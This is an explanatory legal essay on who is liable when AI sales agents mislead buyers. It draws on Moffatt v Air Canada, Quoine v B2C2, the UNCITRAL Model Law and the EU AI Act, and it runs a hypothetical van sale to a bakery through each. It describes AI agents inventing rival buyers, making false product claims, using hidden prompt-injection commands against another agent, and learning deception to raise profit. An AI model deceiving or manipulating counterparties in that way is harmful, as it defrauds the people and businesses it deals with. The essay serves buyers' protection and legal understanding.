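*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how little a customer may need to prove. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but couldn't get the refund.

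The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, the statement had to be untrue or misleading, the airline had to have made it negligently, Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on it, and the reliance had to have caused a loss. None of these elements concerns intention, so it didn't matter why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. A company that takes too little care over its chatbot's answers is liable for mistakes as well as lies. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's own webpage showed that it was wrong.

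Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. He also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

Air Canada's contract defence failed because it never produced the terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of the true bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 a flight. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

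The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. It was also an easy case on the facts because the webpage contradicted the chatbot. A mechanic could similarly contradict a claim about a gearbox, but a screenshot of the claim about a rival buyer would prove only that the agent made it, not whether it was true.

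A warning to customers might also change the result. In Walters v OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received it had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. Defamation has different rules, but a dealer could make a similar argument against a buyer who had read "Our assistant can make mistakes."

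### Whose knowledge counts when a machine spoke

Fraud and mistake depend on what somebody knew, which creates a problem if no person saw the message. An English court faced a similar problem in Armstrong v Strain (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew about its structural problems, and his estate agent, who didn't, gave a buyer a false assurance. The court refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement, because neither man had been dishonest. A dealer might be in much the same position if it had the true repair record in its files but its AI agent never consulted it.

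The leading decision on automated trades is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017, a fault cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. B2C2's program then sold the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin per unit, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

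Quoine argued that the buyers on the other side had made a mistake about the price. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, this defence works only if one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other is aware of it. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court examined what its programmer had known. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, it asked two things:

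- Did the programmer know, or should he have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer?
- Did he act to take advantage of that mistake?

The programmer had set the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data, and the court found that he wasn't trying to exploit anyone's error. The majority also thought the mistake was about how the exchange worked rather than about a term of the contract, and it held Quoine liable. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have recognised a serious error at once.

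The majority's approach in Quoine depended on the program being deterministic. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to do, so the programmer's knowledge is a fair substitute for the program's. An LLM, however, can invent a rival buyer even if its developer wrote nothing about rivals. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that situation, a question Quoine did not settle.

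One part of the ruling would help the bakery. The court considered what the programmer knew up to the time of the contract, while the lower court had considered only what the programmer knew at the time of programming. If judges applied this to AI agents, a dealer who learned last month that its agent was inventing rivals, and left it running, could hardly claim not to have known when the bakery signed. Customers who catch a false claim should therefore report it to the dealer in writing, even if they don't intend to sue.

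### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The published text (UNCITRAL, 2025) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even if the result is unexpected, and using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from obeying the law.

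These rules would defeat an argument like Air Canada's, but they determine only whose statement it was. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind, based on how a person designed the system and the circumstances in which they used it, but decided to leave the matter to judges. The Model Law therefore attributes the gearbox claim to the dealer, but other law determines whether the dealer committed fraud by making it.

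Under an optional article, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This might help a victim of prompt injection. If the dealer's agent used hidden commands to make the bakery's agent accept €25,000, the bakery could argue that it had no reason to expect such a purchase and that the dealer knew this. But a dealer could also use the article to get out of a chatbot's overgenerous offer, as the BMW dealership in Toronto wanted to do, if the customer should have seen that the offer was an error.

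### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
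3. The techniques were meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must have appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice the person would not otherwise have made.
4. That choice caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

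The ban applies even if no human intended the manipulation, which makes it easier to apply on this point than the law of fraud. The Commission explicitly includes systems that learned to deceive because deception improved their performance. That would cover the bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit.

The last two conditions are much harder to meet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes material distortion as a substantial effect that goes beyond lawful persuasion. Financial loss can count as significant harm, depending on its severity and scale and on how vulnerable the affected people are. An overpayment of €400 on one van probably isn't significant, but the same overcharge across thousands of customers might be. To show such a pattern, a regulator would need to compare many deals, which one buyer can't do. The Future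 of Privacy Forum adds that false output from a hallucinating system is not a prohibited practice if the provider has warned users that the system can hallucinate.

The guidelines also describe the ban as protecting natural persons. If the dealer's agent deceived only the bakery's agent, it is doubtful that anyone's behaviour was distorted in the required sense. Individual consumers have an easier route under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, because they need only show that a practice was likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The bakery can't use this route because it is a business.

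A breach can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bakery would receive none of the fine and would still need a claim under national law to recover its money. Under the Act, it can complain to its national market surveillance authority, if there is one. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that most member states would miss the August deadline for setting up these authorities. Enforcement is at an early stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, concerns AI labs, not sales agents like the van dealer's.

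### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the Act is narrower and easier to check. Since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), agents that negotiate or conclude contracts must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Calling the agent an "assistant" isn't enough by itself, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions.

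How far this helps depends on the AI's role in the negotiation.

| Situation | Must the AI disclose itself? |
|---|---|
| A person faces an AI agent | Yes, and also whom it acts for |
| An AI agent faces another AI agent | Not if its output isn't meant to reach a person |
| A user consults an AI adviser | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| A person faces someone whom an AI coaches | No, if that person properly reviews and sends the messages |

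The duty therefore doesn't help with the situation that is hardest to notice, a human negotiator with a hidden AI coach. Another rule, which requires generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can read, may sometimes help. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) adds that providers must also provide a means of detection. In principle, the bakery could test a salesperson's email for a mark, although a mark in a short text may not survive editing.

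William Fry puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50's transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and notes that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make a system's conduct lawful. An agent that discloses that it is an AI may still be lying about the goods.

### Records to keep

The bakery should save a full export of the conversation, with dates and the web address. Moffatt won with one screenshot, but a full export is harder to dispute than a cropped image. The bakery should also keep the original advertisement, its other quotes, and the valuation it wrote down before the talks. If it used its own AI agent, it needs that agent's instructions, logs and model version, since the dealer may argue that the agent misunderstood a true statement.

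A short note written at signing is also useful, for example "We agreed to €18,000 because the agent said the gearbox was new and another buyer had offered more." The note is evidence that those statements influenced the decision, and it is more convincing than a recollection first offered after the gearbox fails.

### Getting the other side's prompts and logs

Once a case is under way, a court can order the dealer to hand over evidence that the bakery could not see during the negotiation. English procedural rules define a document as anything in which information is recorded. American federal rules cover electronically stored information that is relevant and proportionate to the case. Both sets of rules can cover an agent's instructions, its conversations with other customers and its reasoning logs, which can show whether it planned to mislead. Both also allow orders against outsiders, such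 as the company that hosts the model. The dealer can object that the material is confidential, legally privileged or too expensive to collect.

AI companies have already had to produce such records. In the New York copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

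The bakery may be unable to use these powers in a dispute over one van. The ordinary English disclosure rules don't apply to small claims, and in a larger case the search could cost more than the overpayment. The logs may also no longer exist. American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A dealer that routinely deletes chats after 30 days, before anyone complains, may face no penalty. As soon as the bakery suspects manipulation, it should ask the dealer in writing to preserve the conversation, the instructions and the logs.

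### Contract terms that make detection possible

A contract can give the bakery access to these records without a lawsuit. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a starting point, though it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. It is for businesses that let automated systems deal with each other. Under its terms, each side warrants that it uses a type of system the contract allows and that the system's settings match the agreed limits. The draft has no clause on logging or audits, so the bakery would have to add its own.

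It would also need to be careful with the draft's treatment of "unexpected outcomes". In one version, a party isn't bound by an action of its system that falls outside the parameters in the contract. If those parameters forbid false claims and the dealer's agent lies about the gearbox, the dealer might use this safeguard for the bakery as its own defence, arguing that the lie was an unexpected outcome and so not its responsibility.

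| Term | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Facts | The dealer warrants each listed claim, such as the age of the gearbox |
| AI use | The dealer states which AI systems took part, including any that coached its staff |
| Responsibility | Factual statements by the dealer's agent count as the dealer's own, even if unexpected |
| Logging | The dealer keeps messages, instructions, model versions and any reasoning logs for a fixed period, and obtains them from its AI supplier |
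| Audit | An independent auditor may check a random sample of claims against the dealer's records and report only the result |

The audit term would put the random checks from the previous section into practice. An auditor who reports only results could see other customers' conversations without passing them on. The logging term should mention the supplier because, as UNCITRAL's guide explains, the parties may not have access to information about how a system operates if an outside company runs it.

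A logging duty that begins at signature does not cover the negotiation. A chain of bakeries that buys flour every month can agree on these terms in a framework contract before its agents start to bargain. A single bakery buying a van has less leverage, but it can ask for a one-page agreement before the talks, and a seller's refusal to keep any records would be useful to know about.

The bakery should also look for a clause stating that it has not relied on anything outside the written contract. English courts can refuse to enforce such a clause if it is unreasonable, and it won't protect a dealer from its own fraud. Delaware courts, however, have upheld clear clauses between experienced businesses, even where one side claimed that the other had lied during the talks. The safest response is to copy every claim that affected the price into the contract. If the dealer's agent has praised the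 new gearbox but the dealer won't put those claims in writing, the bakery has reason to doubt them before it pays.
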